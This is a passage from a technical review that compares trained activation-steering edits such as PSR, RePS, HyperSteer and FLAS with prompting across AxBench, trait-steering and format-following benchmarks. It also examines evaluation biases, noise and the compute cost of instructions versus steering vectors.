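S-PSR edits a single layer, while A-PSR edits every layer, with separate w, u and b for each. In A-PSR, each layer's edit acts on activations that edits in earlier layers have already changed. On Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, A-PSR has 119,834 parameters, less than 0.005 per cent of the model's total.

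Heyman and Vandeputte compare two training targets. One is the language-modelling objective on the example answer. The other makes the edited activations match those of the prompted run, by minimising the mean of the squared differences

‖hᵢ (edited) − hᵢ (with the instruction)‖²

summed over the edited layer and all the layers above it. This gives training much more detail to work with. With A-PSR on Gemma-2-2B, each token has 26 × 2,304, or about 60,000, target numbers, while the language-modelling objective has only the probability of the next token.

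In most of their experiments, Heyman and Vandeputte have the prompted model write the example answers. They then discard answers that a judge rates as not showing the behaviour or not making sense, so the edit learns from cases where the prompt worked. The AxBench example answers come from GPT-4o-mini instead. The prompted Gemma model only reads an answer that it might not have managed to write, and the edit learns how the instruction changes Gemma's activations as it reads.

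*Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* also varies the strength by token, because it argues that applying a vector uniformly to all tokens degrades a model's capabilities. It proposes steering a token only when its activation is on the misaligned side of a boundary. This targets tokens where the behaviour is missing, whereas PSR steers tokens where the instruction would have acted.

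### PSR on AxBench

Heyman and Vandeputte tested every combination of layers (one or all), strength (constant or token-specific), and the two training targets. All scores are for the concept lists at layer 20.

| Edit | Training target | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | – | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| RePS vector | preference loss | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| One layer, constant | text | 0.504 | 0.633 |
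| One layer, constant | activations | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| One layer, token-specific (S-PSR) | text | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| One layer, token-specific (S-PSR) | activations | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| All layers, constant | text | 0.792 | 0.757 |
| All layers, constant | activations | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| All layers, token-specific (A-PSR) | text | 0.690 | 0.827 |
| All layers, token-specific (A-PSR) | activations | 0.871 | 1.120 |

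On the 9B model, token-specific strength adds the least of three changes, despite its prominence in the method. A constant vector at one layer, trained on text, gains 0.270 from matching activations, another 0.150 from editing all the layers, and a final 0.067 from letting the strength vary by token. With activation matching at a single layer, token-specific strength makes almost no difference (0.900 against 0.903). Wu and colleagues had also found no significant gain when they let RePS learn a strength for each token.

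A constant vector at one layer of the 9B model scores 0.903 when trained to match activations and 0.892 when trained with RePS, so a preference loss is not the only way to improve on the language-modelling objective. The 0.270 gain from changing the target overstates the improvement, because Wu and colleagues had already raised the language-modelling vector's score to 0.788, partly by sampling larger steering factors. Compared with that score, activation matching adds 0.115 and RePS adds 0.104.

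Editing all layers instead of one helps more than either of the other changes, so the loss was probably not the main obstacle on the 9B model. An all-layer edit trained with RePS has not been tested, and it would show whether the two improvements add up.

Activation matching lowers the single-layer scores on the 2B model, where a constant vector falls from 0.504 to 0.311, possibly because the prompt works poorly on this model and its activations are a weaker example to copy. The position of the edit may matter too. Layer 20 is about three quarters of the way up the 2B model but only halfway up the 9B, so the 2B has fewer layers left to process the change.

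A-PSR leads because it includes the concept more often. On the 2B model, its average concept rating is 1.064 against the prompt's 0.719, but its rating for relevance to the user's request is 1.427 against 1.760. On the 9B model, A-PSR's concept rating is 1.202 against the prompt's 1.055, and its relevance rating is 1.743 against 1.858. An operator who gives relevance more weight than AxBench's formula does might still prefer the prompt, especially on the 2B model.

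The lead of 0.045 on the 9B model is small, but it was measured on 500 concepts. If A-PSR's scores vary across concepts about as much as the scores of Bao and colleagues' vectors do, the standard error of the difference is about 0.02, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

An independent test by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, supports the same conclusion. They generated new training data with a different language model and chose one steering factor per method instead of one per concept. The table gives the increase in the AxBench-style score over the unsteered model for 50 text concepts and requests in English.

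| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.844 | 1.028 |
| A-PSR, activation matching or text not distinguished | 0.947 | 1.180 |
| S-PSR | 0.321 | 0.935 |
| RePS vector | 0.633 | 0.879 |

Yang and colleagues' settings don't specify which of the two training targets they used for PSR. The lead also depends on having enough examples. In another of their tests, which used a sixth of the training data, A-PSR gained 0.628 on the 2B model and 0.914 on the 9B, while prompting gained 0.785 and 1.062. They also measured eleven side effects, including those on knowledge, mathematics and safety. No activation edit on either model expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt without causing more damage overall.

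### Personality traits

Heyman and Vandeputte also steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. A language model rated how strongly the answers showed each trait, from 0 to 100. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted each edit's strength until its answers were as coherent as those from prompting. All the trained edits in this table use activation matching.

| Trait rating | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
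|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference-in-means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| S-PSR | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| A-PSR | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

Token-specific strength adds 9 to 25 points when the edit acts at one layer. It makes little difference when edits act at every layer, and on Llama-3.2-3B the constant vectors do better.

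The activations suggest why. Heyman and Vandeputte measured the distance between the activations of each edited run and those of the prompted run, as a share of the distance between the unprompted and prompted runs. Just after a constant vector was added at one layer, the edited activations were further from the prompted ones than the unsteered activations were. In later layers they moved closer, and the uneven pattern of the prompted run began to reappear. Later layers can evidently redistribute the vector's uniform effect to some extent, and with constant vectors at every layer, this can happen many times.

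A-PSR came closest to the prompted run. For sycophancy on Llama-3.2-3B, its activations from the tenth layer onwards were closer to those of the prompted run than the activations produced by a paraphrase of the instruction. But A-PSR and the constant all-layer edit both imitated the prompt well with vectors that pointed in quite different directions, so one can't tell from a vector how the model represents the trait.

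### Format instructions

Formats are harder for these edits. Heyman and Vandeputte trained a separate edit for each of 12 instruction types from IFEval, a benchmark of rules that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters, avoiding commas or producing JSON (a structured data format). The figures are the percentage of answers that followed the rule. They are for edits trained on text, which usually worked better here than edits trained to match activations.

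| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering or instruction | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Constant vector, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| S-PSR | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Constant vectors, all layers | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| A-PSR | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompting | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Prompting and constant vector, one layer | 78.9 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 91.5 |
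| Prompting and S-PSR | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

Prompting beats the best edit on Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-9B, but its lead is large only on Gemma-2-9B, at 13.8 points. An edit scores highest on the other two models.

Token-specific strength appears to matter a great deal, since S-PSR scores 44 to 53 points higher than a constant vector at the same layer. A format requires different things at different places, such as a title at the start and a closing quotation mark at the end, while a topic can come up almost anywhere.

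But these tests fixed the steering factor at 1, which can leave a trained vector too small to have much effect. This affects PSR less because its strength is a product of u and the activation. Activations have large norms, so a small change in u can change the strength a lot. Some of the difference between S-PSR and the constant vector may therefore come from how quickly the edits reach a useful size in training.

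### What the format failures say about rank

Two separate limits contribute to the edits' failures. Five of the 12 instruction types have a detail that varies between requests, such as whether the answer should have two sections or three. A single edit for "multiple sections" can't receive that number. Raising its rank wouldn't help, because the number isn't in the prompt that the steered model sees.

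Without those five types, the picture changes:

| Seven types without a variable detail | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 67.6 | 67.8 | 63.4 | 85.4 |
| A-PSR | 78.8 | 77.6 | 68.7 | 78.1 |

A-PSR now leads on three of the four models, and the gap on Gemma-2-9B falls to 7.3 points.

The other limit does concern rank. For several instruction types, Heyman and Vandeputte found that training barely reduced the distance between the edited activations and the prompted ones, and they concluded that a rank-1 edit can't reproduce the effect of those instructions. The strength of a PSR edit can vary from token to token, but at any one layer it always moves the activations along the same line. An instruction to write JSON plausibly has to move them in different directions at different tokens, for example to produce a quotation mark at one token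 and a colon at the next.

An edit can produce the requested format without copying the prompt's effect on activations. On Phi-3-mini, A-PSR followed 48.8 per cent of the full set of instructions when trained to match activations, but 69.0 per cent when trained on text, which lets the edit produce the same output through different activations. On Gemma-2-9B, accuracy was almost the same for the two targets, at 71.3 per cent for activations and 71.9 per cent for text, but coherence was rated 95.1 out of 100 with the activation target and 82.3 with the text target. Matching activations may therefore protect the quality of the answer even when the match is imperfect.

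Heyman and Vandeputte suggest extending PSR to higher ranks. If rank is the obstacle, training edits of rank 1, 2 and 4 on the same instruction types should bring the activations closer to the prompted ones as the rank increases. But extra rank helps only if the edits can be trained to use it well, and LoReFT's low scores on the larger Gemma models suggest they may not be.

### Using the prompt and the edit together

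Combining an edit with an instruction gave the highest format scores on all four models. Adding S-PSR to the prompt raised accuracy from 61.8 to 85.5 per cent on Mistral-7B and from 85.7 to 93.1 per cent on Gemma-2-9B. The instruction can supply details that the edit lacks, such as the number of sections, while the edit makes the model more likely to comply.

An edit that does little alone can still help when combined with an instruction. The constant vector at one layer raised Gemma-2-9B only from 11.4 to 13.4 per cent without an instruction, but from 85.7 to 91.5 per cent with one. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* had already reported that vectors can improve compliance when the instruction is present.

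Adding S-PSR to the prompt reduces coherence somewhat on most models. The coherence rating fell by 2.4 points on Phi-3-mini, 4.1 on Gemma-2-2B and 6.0 on Mistral-7B, but by only 0.2 on Gemma-2-9B. These tests don't address whether the combination also holds up against users who try to override the instruction.

### Can an edit outdo the prompt it copies?

An edit trained to imitate prompting can beat prompting. One reason, according to the conference page for *Steer Like the LLM*, is that the edit learns from the cases where prompting succeeds. If a model follows an instruction 65 per cent of the time, the edit can be trained on only those answers, so it doesn't learn to imitate the failures.

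On AxBench, the edit has two further advantages: a strength tuned for each concept and example answers from GPT-4o-mini. A-PSR's lead there could come from any of these three advantages.

The seven simpler format types are a cleaner test, because the steering factor stayed at 1 and the prompted models wrote their own example answers. A-PSR still beat its teacher by 11.2 points on Phi-3-mini, 9.8 on Gemma-2-2B and 5.3 on Mistral-7B, with slightly more coherent answers on all three. Selecting the successful answers therefore seems to be enough to beat the teacher, at least when the prompt often fails.

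A-PSR has less room to improve on a prompt that seldom fails. The format prompts that A-PSR beat all scored below 70 per cent, and the one that beat A-PSR scored 85.4 per cent. On the personality traits, A-PSR gained 12 points on Qwen, where the prompt was weakest, and at most one point on the Llama models. On AxBench, its lead was 0.140 on the 2B model and 0.045 on the 9B. Since prompting works better as models get better at following instructions, this advantage may continue to shrink.

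The method also needs a prompt that works at least some of the time, because it learns from the prompt's successes. So far, it has replaced only single instructions. According to the conference page, it can't yet replace a full system prompt, which may contain dozens of instructions that apply under different conditions.

### HyperSteer: a network that writes the vector

RePS and PSR need training examples and a training run for every concept, while HyperSteer needs them only once. HyperSteer is a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the parameters of another network. In this case, it outputs a steering vector.

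The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the Gemma model that it will steer, without some of the last layers. It works as follows:

1. It takes a description of the concept, such as "references to legal terminology", and processes it as a language model would.
2. At each of its layers, an added attention module brings in information from the steered model's activations on the user's request.
3. A small feed-forward network turns the final vector at the description's last token into a steering vector.
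4. The steered model adds that vector at layer 20, to every token.

The vector therefore depends on both the concept and the request but is the same for every token. Sun and colleagues trained the hypernetwork with the language-modelling objective on about 16,000 AxBench concepts, with 72 example answers for each and no rejected answers. They also tried simpler versions, including one that processes only the description and another that takes the request as additional text instead of reading the steered model's activations.

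Held-in scores are for concepts in the hypernetwork's training data, tested on new requests, and held-out scores are for concepts absent from that data.

| Method | 2B, held-in | 2B, held-out | 9B, held-in | 9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, request as text | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
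| HyperSteer, request through activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

On the 9B model, HyperSteer scores 1.091 on concepts seen in training (held-in), practically tied with prompting at 1.075. Prompting is well ahead on new (held-out) concepts, scoring 1.091 against HyperSteer's 0.934. The repeated 1.091 is a coincidence. Heyman and Vandeputte's comparison uses HyperSteer's held-in score, which is appropriate because PSR also trains on the concepts in the test.

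Sun and colleagues write in their limitations section that they experimented only with Gemma-2-2B, but they also report scores and training settings for the 9B model. That statement is probably left over from an earlier draft.

HyperSteer matches prompting on familiar concepts using a single vector at one layer and the ordinary language-modelling objective. RePS scored 0.892 with the same kind of edit on the 9B model. Therefore, neither the loss nor the restriction to one direction can fully explain why RePS fell short. Unlike RePS, HyperSteer learns from thousands of concepts at once and fits the vector to each request. Fitting the vector to the request accounts for much of the result, because the version that processes only the description scores 0.751.

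### What HyperSteer costs

Sun and colleagues compared the training cost with that of ReFT-r1, which takes about 666 trillion operations per concept. They trained HyperSteer on c concepts until it matched ReFT-r1's loss on a test set of ten, then divided the cost by c. The results fit the curve

cost per concept = 87.7 + 1,521 e^(−0.0034c)

in trillions of operations. That gives about 1,560 for ten concepts, 138 for a thousand and 88 for the full set. By this formula, HyperSteer becomes cheaper than ReFT-r1 at around 285 concepts. For an operator who wants a handful of concepts, separate edits are cheaper.

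The curve doesn't include the memory and compute needed to use the hypernetwork. The hypernetwork for Gemma-2-2B has almost exactly as many parameters as Gemma-2-2B, so an operator needs roughly twice the memory, and the hypernetwork has to run again for each new request. Neither the hypernetwork nor prompting needs training for a new concept, and prompting scores higher.

Sun and colleagues also compared two sources of example answers. GPT-4o-mini's answers are much less natural for Gemma-2-2B than Gemma's own, which might make them harder to learn from, but training on them gave better steering in preliminary runs. The answers that Gemma wrote with a prompt may have been too poor, or GPT-4o-mini may score text like its own higher when it acts as the judge. A larger model that follows prompts well would make a better test.

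### From one vector to several steps

*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLAS (flow-based activation steering), a smaller network with the same purpose. FLAS moves each activation in three steps instead of generating one vector. At each step, a single transformer block computes the next move from the current activation and the concept's description. Different tokens can therefore move in different directions, not just by different amounts. On Gemma-2-2B, FLAS has 97.6 million trainable parameters, less than a twenty-sixth as many as HyperSteer.

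On new concepts, FLAS scored 1.015 on the 2B model and 1.113 on the 9B, with one strength setting for all concepts. Prompting scored 0.762 and 1.091 in Sun and colleagues' tests. FLAS's lead on the 2B model is large, but its 0.022 lead on the 9B means little, because Jin and colleagues tested only 100 concepts and had to draw their own held-out list, so the two scores come from different concepts.

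Jin and colleagues found that the total edits FLAS made at different tokens had an average cosine similarity of only 0.294, and that a version of FLAS with one step instead of three scored 0.837 on the 2B model. They conclude that effective steering requires edits that are nonlinear and vary by position. Heyman and Vandeputte's constant vectors, applied at every layer, scored 1.053 on the 9B model, which counts against such a general claim. FLAS may need several steps because it edits only one layer, whereas an all-layer edit can spread its changes through the network.

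In Yang and colleagues' test on the 9B model, HyperSteer gained 0.913 over the unsteered model and FLAS gained 0.854, both less than the prompt's gain of 1.028. But Yang and colleagues trained both networks on 500 concepts instead of 16,000. In Jin and colleagues' experiments on the 2B model, FLAS overtook prompting on new concepts only after training on between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts.

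## How far the comparison with prompting can be trusted

On Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-32B, the best edits score less than 0.05 above prompting. The way AxBench compares the two could produce a lead that small. The table gives the best AxBench score for each kind of edit and what it took to train. The layers in the column headings identify the concept lists.

| Method | Layers edited | Training data per concept | Loss | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B | Qwen 32B |
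|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | none | none | none | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 | 1.060 |
| DiffMean vector | 1 | 144 answers | none | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | – | – | – |
| Steering vector | 1 | 72 answers | language modelling | 0.736 | 0.568 | 0.821 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 | 0.919 |
| Steering vector | 1 | 72 pairs | RePS or its positive term | 0.769 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 | 0.982 |
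| Steering vector | 1 | 72 answers | activation matching | – | 0.311 | 0.903 | – | – | – | – |
| PrOSV | 1 | 72 pairs | positive term of RePS | 0.803 | – | 0.905 | – | – | – | 1.102 |
| LoRA | 4 | 72 pairs | RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 | – |
| LoReFT | 4 | 72 answers or pairs | language modelling or RePS | 0.768 | 0.805 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.714 | 0.436 | – |
| HyperSteer | 1 | 72 answers, for 16,000 concepts | language modelling | – | 0.742 | 1.091 | – | – | – | – |
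| A-PSR | all | 72 answers | activation matching | – | 0.871 | 1.120 | – | – | – | – |

The best edit scores higher than prompting in four of the seven columns, by 0.04 to 0.14. Prompting scores higher in the other three, by 0.26 to 0.31, but PrOSV, HyperSteer and A-PSR have no scores there. This comparison also favors the edits, because it takes the highest score from up to nine methods, which can be high partly by chance, and compares it with the score of a single prompt.

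### Who gets to tune

AxBench tries each steering vector at 14 strengths on every concept but tests only one wording of the prompt, with one answer per test request, which favours the steering vectors. Jørgensen and Hansen's test has the same imbalance, since they tried each feature at 20 strengths and ran the prompt once on each of the same 20 requests.

It is hard to tell how much the search over steering strengths improves scores. *AxBench* treated LoReFT as a fine-tuning baseline and used a fixed strength. Wu and colleagues later searched over 14 strengths for LoReFT and kept the language-modelling objective. Its score rose by about 0.07 on both 2B lists but fell by 0.04 to 0.06 on the 9B lists. Other training settings changed too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search, but if the search helped a lot, scores should have risen on both models.

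Some edits also beat prompting without a search for the best strength for each concept. PrOSV uses the strength learned in training, and A-PSR still beat prompting when Yang and colleagues used one factor for all concepts. To give prompting an equal chance, one could have GPT-4o-mini write 14 instructions per concept and keep the one that does best on the five tuning requests.

Prompting gets some help from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than Gemma-2-2B, which writes the instruction and may put examples in it. This makes the prompt better than what a hurried user would type, though any operator could do the same. The advantage looks small. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed template that told the model to focus on incorporating the concept. Gemma-2-9B scored 1.03 with it, compared with 1.075 in AxBench, though the 2026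 paper used a different judge and only 50 concepts. GPT-4o-mini also helps the trained edits by writing 72 complete answers per concept for training.

### The same model as author and judge

GPT-4o-mini also rates the answers. An edit trained on GPT-4o-mini's answers may pick up a style that GPT-4o-mini rates highly, while a prompted Gemma model writes in its own style. This would again favour the trained edits. The objection is weaker for A-PSR, which still led when Yang and colleagues used a different model to write the training data.

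The wording of the judge's task may matter more. The instruction rating measures only whether the answer is on the same topic as the request. Xenos and colleagues reproduce the instructions, under which the judge must disregard grammar, coherence and informativeness. An answer about sorting a list in Python can therefore get full marks for relevance even if the code doesn't run. This scoring favours any method that damages the model's reasoning but keeps its answers on topic, as full-sequence vectors did on arithmetic.

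Xenos and colleagues also compared an AI judge, Qwen2.5-32B, with 23 human raters, who scored 296 answers on ten AxBench concepts from four steering methods and an unsteered model. The raters ranked the five in the same order as the judge. Agreement on single answers was much weaker, with a rank correlation of 0.55 for both concept and relevance, and 0.19 for fluency. People gave 77 per cent of the answers full marks for fluency, while the judge gave 59 per cent of them a 1.

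These results support using an AI judge to rank steering methods by their average scores. They don't show that the judge compares edits with prompts fairly, because the study included no prompted answers. If edits produce slightly awkward prose more often than prompts do, a judge that is too strict about fluency would score the edits too low.

### Short answers

AxBench cuts off every answer from the Gemma 2 models at 128 tokens. When Wu and colleagues let prompted models write more, the scores rose with length for almost all of them, and the average peaked at 768 tokens. The short limit therefore probably lowers the scores for prompting. The prompt scores in all four columns where an edit leads come from 128-token answers.

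The size of the effect is uncertain. Wu and colleagues measured it on three concepts and only for prompts, and longer answers might also help edits. Xenos and colleagues allowed 300 tokens, and their prompt scored no higher than AxBench's on Gemma-2-9B. For the Gemma 3 models, Wu and colleagues chose the limit at which prompting did best, so any bias there favors prompting.

### Noise

Wu and colleagues' repeated runs differed by up to 0.05, which is more than the lead of A-PSR or PrOSV on the larger models. But those runs covered only three concepts. If the noise is independent across concepts, it shrinks with the square root of their number, to about 0.009 for an average over 100 concepts and about 0.004 for one over 500.

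Noise of that size is too small to explain A-PSR's lead of 0.045 on the 9B model or RePS's gain of 0.104 over the language-modelling vector. But it casts doubt on the smallest gains on the Gemma 3 models, which are 0.011 for the vector on the 12B and 0.007 and 0.008 for LoRA. The choice of concepts adds uncertainty, especially when only 100 are used.

Wu and colleagues also chose each edit's training settings on those three concepts. Scores can move by 0.05, so the chosen settings may have scored best by luck. A poor choice lowers the edit's score on every concept in the test, so this error doesn't average out. It can only hurt the edits, because prompting has no training settings.

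### Topics that few users would request

*AxBench* acknowledges that the automatic labels it uses as concepts tend towards single words and miss higher-level ideas. The ten in the human study were among the more readable, and they include concepts that few operators would want in every answer, such as references to islands, phrases that indicate accolades, and terms about the regulation of medicines.

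Raters also systematically marked answers down when the concept was out of place, so Xenos and colleagues had to tell them not to.

This choice of concepts probably favours prompting, because an instruction can name even an odd topic, while an edit has to learn a direction for it from 72 examples.

### Broad behaviours and exact words

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether the kind of target matters. Its benchmark, SteerEval, has 72 targets in language style, sentiment and personality, at three levels of detail. A broad target might be to sound enthusiastic, while the middle level specifies a manner, such as celebratory emphasis, and the finest specifies an exact word, such as "hooray".

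They trained on 70 pairs per target and wrote test questions for each, taking care not to give the target away. GPT-4.1-mini rated concept, relevance and fluency from 0 to 4, and the overall score is again the harmonic mean. The table averages their results over Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Target | Unsteered | DiffMean | RePS vector | Prompt | Prompt with three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
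| Broad behaviour | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.89 | 2.85 | 3.14 |
| Manner | 1.02 | 2.80 | 2.75 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Exact word | 0.07 | 0.13 | 1.31 | 2.98 | 3.20 |

On broad behaviours, RePS and the plain prompt are level. On exact words, the prompt scores more than twice as much. Over all levels on Gemma, RePS averages 2.56, the plain prompt 3.10 and the prompt with examples 3.12. (Xu and colleagues' text gives somewhat lower averages for RePS on Gemma than their detailed results do, 1.72 instead of 1.92 for exact words, but the pattern is the same.)

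RePS beats DiffMean by at most about 0.1 at the first two levels. Almost all of its advantage is at the finest level, which tests exact words. On AxBench, RePS scored nearly three times as high as DiffMean at layer 20 of the 9B model, so the AxBench results look more like those at the finest level. Xu and colleagues similarly argue that fine-grained concepts help explain why prompting dominates AxBench.

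The scores of the unsteered models partly support this, because an edit needs to change the model less when the model already tends towards the target. Without steering, a model gets 25 per cent of the maximum score on broad behaviours and 2 per cent on exact words. In Xenos and colleagues' tests, it gets about 8 per cent on AxBench.

RePS may be able to do better than it did in this test. Xu and colleagues chose the steering strength using only five questions per target, and say they don't claim optimal tuning for the finer levels. On Qwen and Llama, the strengths selected for RePS range from 1 to 8, with several at 8, so a wider search might have found better ones.

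That is unlikely to improve the results for exact words. On Llama, the search selected a strength of 1 for 14 of the 24 exact-word targets, which suggests that stronger steering made the answer worse without producing the word.

The prompts could be improved too. Adding three examples raised their average score from 2.90 to 3.24 on Qwen and from 2.90 to 3.35 on Llama. AxBench uses a single untuned wording, so its results may also understate what a prompt can do.

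### Truthfulness, personality and emotion

Xenos and colleagues ran AxBench alongside three tests of broader behaviour. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), is a refinement of DiffMean that needs no gradient training. CCS tries to filter out the accidental differences, such as topic, that end up in a DiffMean vector:

1. Average the activations for each concept, and average those averages to get a common centre.
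2. Subtract the centre from the target concept's average. This gives a first direction δ.
3. For each concept, compute a matrix S that records how far its activations spread from the centre in every direction.
4. Form A = S(target) − r × (average S of the other concepts), where r sets how heavily to penalise shared variation.
5. Keep the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues, and project δ onto the space they span.

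Suppose the first coordinate is the concept, the second is an accidental topic, and δ is (3, 4). If the target's own texts vary by 1 in each direction, S(target) has the rows (10, 12) and (12, 17). If the other concepts spread by 1 along the concept and 60 along the topic, and r = 1, then A has the rows (9, 12) and (12, −43). Its leading eigenvector is about (0.98, 0.21). Projecting δ onto it gives (3.7, 0.8), which keeps the concept component and removes most of the topic component.

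To test this, Xenos and colleagues took about 90 per cent of the examples for ten AxBench concepts from one cluster of topics. The unfiltered vector's score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, while CCS still scored 0.543. Accidental topics may therefore be one reason DiffMean does so badly on AxBench.

For Gemma-2-9B, the ranking depends on the target. The TruthfulQA score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. Personality and emotion are rated from 0 to 100.

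| Method | AxBench | TruthfulQA | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.17 | 79.5 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompting | 1.03 | 71.9 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference of means | 0.48 | 84.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| CCS | 0.84 | 92.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Prompting ranks first on AxBench but scores below even the plain difference of means on the other three tests. CCS beats prompting on those three tests with both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, though its lead on personality with Qwen is only half a point. Heyman and Vandeputte's edits also did well on personality traits.

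However, the comparison used weak prompts. On TruthfulQA, Gemma did worse with the instruction than without it. Google DeepMind's prompt with 256 examples worked much better, though with Gemini and on a multiple-choice version of the test.

The scoring also favored the edits. For personality and emotion, Xenos and colleagues report the highest trait rating at any strength that kept fluency and task adherence above 85, and they chose that strength using the same answers they scored. With at least 55 requests per trait, luck alone probably can't explain the edits' 12.7-point lead on emotion, but the edits still had an advantage because the prompt had no strength to choose. They also didn't test RePS or any other preference-trained vector, so these results provide little evidence about the choice of loss.

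In a further test, Qwen3-8B held 20-turn conversations on five AxBench concepts. Between the first and last turns, the share of replies that were fluent and contained the concept fell from 93 to 80 per cent with CCS and from 91 to 71 per cent with a system prompt. The prompted replies stayed fluent but increasingly left the concept out.

This is a real weakness of an instruction that the model reads only once, although an operator could repeat it. The measure also leaves out whether the later replies answered the user, and that omission favours steering.

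### Why the 2025 survey favours steering

Wehner and colleagues compared methods across 24 papers and reported that manipulating a model's internals controlled behaviour better than prompting in 75 per cent of cases. Their detailed count of 18 wins and 7 losses gives 72 per cent. Either way, the result looks like the opposite of AxBench's.

Part of the difference comes from who ran the tests. Wehner and colleagues warn that most of the comparisons were run by researchers proposing a steering method, who have little reason to spend weeks on the prompt. The count also weights every paper equally, however small its experiment or its margin.

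The models also differ, since AxBench uses instruction-tuned models, while 164 of the 229 experiments in the survey's systematic search, which ended in August 2024, used base models, which developers haven't trained on human preferences. Instructions work poorly on a model that hasn't learned to follow them. The survey's count covers all the steering experiments, including those without a prompting baseline.

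The kind of target probably matters most. Much of the work in the survey concerns truthfulness, refusal, sentiment and personality, whereas AxBench tests for specific content. Using the same three models, Xenos and colleagues found that prompting did better on one kind of target and steering did better on the other. Xu and colleagues found that RePS fell behind as the target got narrower. So a steering method can win most of the survey's comparisons and still lose on AxBench. Neither result shows how the edits would compare with a carefully tuned prompt on broad behaviours.

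### What a 100-token instruction costs

An edit that only matches prompting could still be worth using if it needed much less computation or memory. Stanford NLP's post on the overhead of steering gives conflicting figures for how much a 100-token instruction adds at 4,096 tokens of context. The extra computation is 0.028 per cent by the post's formula but 0.06 per cent in its table. The extra memory is about 2.5 per cent in one place and less than 0.06 per cent in another.

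The formula covers a single attention head with 64 entries and leaves out the feed-forward layers. A model with the dimensions of Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, each with 32 heads of 128 entries, so one token's keys and values take up 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 numbers. A hundred tokens take up 26.2 million, and the whole context takes up 1.07 billion.

For each new token, the model does one multiplication and one addition for every stored number and for each of its roughly 6.6 billion weights, or about 7.7 billion of each in total. A steering vector at one layer needs 4,096 stored numbers and 4,096 additions per token.

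| At 4,096 tokens of context | 100-token instruction | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Extra numbers to store | 26.2 million | 4,096 |
| As a share of the stored keys and values | 2.4% | 0.0004% |
| Extra operations per new token | 26.2 million | 4,096 |
| As a share of all operations | 0.34% | 0.00005% |

The instruction adds 6,400 times as much overhead as the vector, but that is still only a third of a per cent. For a 400-token instruction, the same calculation gives 1.4 per cent, a little more than the post's "well under 1%".

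These figures leave out the computation needed to process the instruction itself. With that included, a 100-token instruction adds about 2.6 per cent to the computation for the whole 4,096-token request. An operator who puts the same instruction at the start of every request can store its keys and values and avoid most of the added computation.

Training a vector also takes compute, which the savings at inference must offset. With the schedule that Wu and colleagues used for RePS on Gemma-2-9B, the model processes 72 pairs 18 times, in two directions. If each reply and its question total 200 tokens, and the backward pass takes as much compute as the forward pass, training takes about as much compute as a forward pass over two million tokens. At the savings above, the vector offsets this after roughly 20,000 requests of this length if the model processes the instruction anew each time, and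 after about 140,000 if the operator stores the processed instruction.
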